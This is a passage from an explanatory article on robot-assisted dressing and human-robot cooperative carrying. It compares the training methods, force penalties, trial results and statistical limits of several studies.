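length of the forearm + 5 × length covered above the elbow

The factor of five encourages the robot to turn at the elbow instead of stopping there. To prepare the policy for real clothes, Wang and colleagues also cropped, thinned and thickened the garment in the simulated camera's view.

Seventeen people aged 19 to 29 then held their arms still in five poses while the robot dressed them in five garments, from a sleeveless vest to a long-sleeved cardigan. Of the 510 trials, 425 used the final policy and 85 used a comparison policy trained on all the arm positions at once.

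Over its 425 trials, the final policy covered an average of 86 per cent of the arm's length. Failed attempts also add to this average. A sleeve that gets stuck at the elbow scores 50 per cent if the forearm and upper arm are equally long. The policy covered 71 per cent of the upper arm on average, and the sleeve reached a mark four-fifths of the way from the elbow to the shoulder in 57 per cent of trials. The gap between whole-arm coverage and reaching the mark is wider for the comparison policy, which covered 63 per cent of the arm but got the sleeve to the mark in only 1 per cent of its trials. In the final policy's 85 trials with the same people, poses and garments, the sleeve reached the mark 66 per cent of the time.

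The simulation had predicted these results fairly well. In simulation, the imitation method covered 68 per cent of the upper arm and the comparison method 34 per cent. In the matched trials with people, they covered 74 and 26 per cent. The garments and arm positions differed between the two settings, so part of the agreement may be luck, but the imitation method clearly did much better in both.

A test on a manikin helps to separate the two gaps. With the same robot, camera and clothes, the final policy reached the manikin's shoulder mark in all 50 attempts. People who held a similar pose were harder to dress. Both tests used real cloth, so the difference must have come from the people. Wang and colleagues suggest that some arm shapes were absent from the policy's training, and that people moved without noticing.

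### Arms that move

Many people who need help with dressing find it hard to hold an arm in the air for a minute. Wang and colleagues briefly tested the robot with one volunteer who moved. It handled continuous movements of up to 10 centimetres but failed when she bent her elbow inwards by 10 degrees after the camera had scanned her arm.

Hao and colleagues made movement the main subject of their study. They prepared the policy in four steps:

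1. They trained it in FleX on still arms, but let it see only the parts of the arm that the sleeve did not hide.
2. They ran this policy on eight people, each of whom made eight different arm movements in three garments. These 192 trials gave them recordings of what the camera saw and of the force at the gripper.
3. They scored the recordings. A simulator can report how far a sleeve has got, but a camera can't, so a vision-language model compared pairs of images and chose the one with the jacket further on. The researchers combined 4,000 such judgements with 4,000 that simply assumed that later images were better, and trained a network to predict the reward from them.
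4. They fine-tuned the policy on the scored recordings, with force as an additional input.

The score in the last two steps also included a penalty for force:

penalty = −min(1, F/8)²

Here F is the force in newtons. A pull of 4 newtons gives a penalty of 0.25, and a pull of 8 newtons or more gives a penalty of 1. The researchers chose 8 because 95 per cent of the forces in the recordings were below it. The penalty has only a tenth of the weight of progress, so the robot can still pull firmly when getting the sleeve on requires it.

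The same research group's earlier system used force differently. A thesis on it, *Leveraging Vision, Force Sensing, and Language Feedback for Deformable Object Manipulation*, describes a policy trained in simulation and a separate force-prediction model trained on real robot data. The robot discarded any action that the model predicted would pull too hard. Hao and colleagues argue that this works less well when the person's arm is moving, since the force depends on where the arm goes next.

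They tested all three versions on 12 people aged 21 to 39, with two garments and four of seven movements that had not appeared in the recordings. People lowered their arm, waved, scratched their head, used a phone or improvised. The robot used the fine-tuned policy in 168 of the 264 trials, and the unadapted simulation policy and the version with the force filter in 48 each. With the fine-tuned policy, the garments covered 85 per cent of the whole arm and 74 per cent of the upper arm.

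Hao and colleagues compared the three versions directly in 48 trials each, using the same movements and garments. The fine-tuned policy covered the most of the arm, and on their project page they report that the other two often failed to get past the upper arm. According to a secondary summary, the garment covered 79 per cent of the upper arm with the fine-tuned policy, 63 per cent with the unadapted policy and 50 per cent with the force filter. People also rated the fine-tuned policy significantly higher than either alternative for success, appropriate force and comfort, but its lead over the unadapted policy for robustness to their movements was not significant.

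The study with people doesn't show whether the force readings or the extra practice made the difference. Hao and colleagues examined this in a second simulator, Assistive Gym, which stood in for the real world. Assistive Gym can move a simulated arm, though it models limbs as plain cylinders. They ran 1,680 trials of each version in it.

| How the policy was trained | Upper arm covered |
|---|---|
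| In FleX only | 36% |
| In FleX, with the force filter added | 37% |
| Only on 204 recorded trials from the second simulator, with force | 49% |
| In FleX, then fine-tuned on those trials without force | 44% |
| In FleX, then fine-tuned on those trials with force | 64% |

The policy that skipped training on still arms covered 15 percentage points less than the full method. Fine-tuning without force gained only eight points over the unadapted policy, and adding force gained another 20. Both the forces and the cloth were simulated, so the gains may differ in size with real sleeves.

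Even the fine-tuned policy did poorly when people lowered their arm. The sleeve covered 60 per cent of the arm, compared with 84 to 93 per cent for the other movements. The sleeve hid nearly all of a lowered arm from the camera. Some people also found the movement difficult in a tight sleeve and pulled hard enough to drag the garment and the gripper down. The recordings may have contained few such pulls, because the garments in those sessions had wide or elastic sleeves.

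### Why 86 and 85 per cent are different results

The two headline figures are almost equal, which could suggest that two years of work and 192 real trials achieved nothing. But the tests had little in common:

| | Wang and colleagues | Hao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The person's arm | Still, in five poses | Moving during the trial |
| What the robot knew about the arm | A full scan from before the sleeve covered it | Only what the camera could see at the time |
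| Garments | Five, some short-sleeved, elastic or sleeveless | Two with long, narrow sleeves that did not stretch |
| Training on real people | None | 192 trials with eight people |
| Trials behind the figure | 425 with 17 people | 168 with 12 people |

Hao and colleagues' test was harder in nearly every respect, so matching the earlier figure was an achievement. Their comparison with the unadapted policy is better evidence of progress, because both versions were tested on the same moving arms and sleeves.

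Neither study reports recruiting anyone with a motor impairment. Hao and colleagues used large movements to stand in for tremors, spasms and changes of posture. But a healthy volunteer who scratches her head can stop when the sleeve tightens, and can probably free a caught cuff without thinking, while someone with weak muscles may be unable to do either. In Clegg and colleagues' simulation, policies that had always succeeded with an able partner succeeded only about half the time with a weak one, and a similar drop with real patients would not be surprising. Even the young volunteers got tired. Wang and colleagues found that most people's arms were sore after 30 trials, and Hao and colleagues stopped at 22 because of arm fatigue.

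### Passing information through a load

When a robot helps a person dress, the person mostly receives help. Two people carrying a table share the work and can coordinate without speaking because each feels the other push and pull on it.

Suppose a person and a robot move a heavy box on castors. If each pushes it forwards with 10 newtons, the net force is 20 newtons. If the person pushes forwards with 30 newtons and the robot pulls back with 10, the net force is again 20, and the box moves in the same way. A camera that tracked only the box could not distinguish the two cases, but the partners could, because in the second case part of their effort cancels out and each can sense the other's resistance.

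That resistance is informative but ambiguous. A backward tug may mean that the partner wants to slow down, has seen a doorstep or has lost her grip. Carriers have to use the situation and what happens next to interpret the tug.

A simple controller shows how leading and following can change hands. The robot chooses its speed v from its own plan and from the force F that it feels in the direction of travel:

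v = λ × planned speed + (1 − λ) × F/b

Here b is the force needed to move the robot at one metre a second when it only follows, and λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot plans to walk forwards at 0.5 metres a second, b is 40, and the person pulls back with 20 newtons, making F/b −0.5. If λ is 1, the robot leads and keeps walking forwards. If λ is 0, it follows and walks backwards at the same speed, and at 0.5 it stops. The robot can give up the lead and take it back without any spoken agreement by lowering λ when a pull persists and raising it again when the pull ends.

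Two partners carrying a load will stand still if both only follow, since each waits for the other to push, and will work against each other if both only lead. If both adapt at once, they can alternate between both following and both leading, so a simulated partner that never adapts is a poor test of a carrying robot.

*It Takes Two* (Ng, Liu and Kennedy, 2022) trained a robot on recordings of people instead of programming roles. Pairs of people steered a simulated table past obstacles, and a network learned to predict where such a pair would take it next. When partnered with a person, the robot completed the task more often than one using a standard path planner, and it moved the table more like people do. In the physical demonstration, a small wheeled robot carried the load with another wheeled robot controlled by a person. The person could see the load but did not hold it, so the test left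 out the forces carriers normally feel in their hands.

### Carrying with a humanoid

The person did share a load with the robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, in *Cognition to Control*, the March 2026 study that replaced measurements of a simulated carrier with those of a real one without retraining. The robot's software has three layers. A vision-language model picks points on the floor that the load should pass through. Twice a second, a learned policy sets the robot's walking and turning speeds, standing height, lean and wrist positions. A much faster controller carries out these commands while keeping the robot balanced.

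In simulation, the two carriers learned separate policies but earned the same reward:

reward = α × progress towards the next point − β × tilt of the load − γ × (1 if they drop it)

This formula does not specify who leads. The robot's input includes 13 numbers for the partner's position, speed and posture. In the laboratory, a motion-capture system supplied these numbers for the real person.

The comparison policy used the same three layers but learned by single-agent reinforcement learning, which usually treats the partner as part of the surroundings.

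| Task with a person | Single-agent policy | Jointly trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing and turning a load | 5 of 5, 74 seconds | 5 of 5, 65 seconds |
| Moving a load through narrow spaces | 2 of 5, 102 seconds | 5 of 5, 82 seconds |
| Carrying a very long object | 2 of 5, 114 seconds | 4 of 5, 87 seconds |

The jointly trained policy also kept the load steadier. In narrow spaces, for example, the load tilted at an average of 2.4 degrees a second instead of 3.2.

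Five trials per task can show that the method works on a real robot, but not how often. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 48 to 100 per cent, and four out of five with 28 to 99 per cent. The evidence for a difference between the two policies is also weak on each task. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good policies would produce a split at least as uneven as five successes against two 17 per cent of the time, and one at least as uneven as four against two 52 per cent of the time. Over all 15 trials per policy, the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed 14 successes against nine would still be 8 per cent. The same policy also had the shorter times throughout, which adds some support, but the study doesn't report how much the times varied or how many people took part.

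The policy did at least as well with a real partner as in simulation, where it succeeded in 80 to 84 per cent of attempts on each type of task. Any improvement could be due to chance, since a policy that succeeds 83 per cent of the time will succeed five times in a row in about 39 per cent of such tests. The study also can't show whether simulation and reality rank methods in the same order, because it compared the policy with different methods in each. The paper's conclusion attributes a 45.6 per cent gain over scripted robots to the real-world experiments, but that figure comes from the simulated results.

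*Cognition to Control* also reports that the robot and the person passed the lead back and forth smoothly, but the evidence is a series of photographs. The robot may not have learned about the person's intentions through the load, because its policy receives positions, speeds and a contact signal, but no measure of force. In the example with the box on castors, the robot would get the same readings of the box's motion whether the person was helping or working against the robot. Force sensors in the handles could show how often the two worked against each other and which of them gave way.
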